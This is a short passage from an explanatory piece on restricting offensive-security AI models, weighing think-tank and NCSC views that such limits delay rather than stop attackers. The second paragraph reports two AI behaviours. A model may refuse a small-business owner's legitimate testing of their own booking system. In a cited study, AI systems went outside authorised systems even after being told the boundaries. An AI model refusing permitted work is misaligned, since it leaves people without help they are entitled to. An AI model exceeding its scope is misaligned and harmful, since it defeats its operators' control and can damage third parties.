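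A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, makes the broader objection that Mythos is one of a class of systems that will probably spread, and points to similar work at OpenAI and a Chinese security company. The NCSC's observation that attackers already use cheap open models and illegal resellers supports this. The limits probably delay some attackers without stopping them permanently. A delay helps a lot if software makers and owners use it to fix vulnerabilities, but it won't help an owner who never installs the updates.

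An ordinary model will probably draft the clinic manager's threat model but may refuse to attack the finished booking system to test its safeguards. The manager isn't a security professional, so applying for more access may not work, while criminals can use less restricted models. AI developers could let people test systems they can prove they own. They would also need to keep the AI from going outside those systems. Yu and colleagues' testers often failed to do this, even after telling the AI where the boundaries were.
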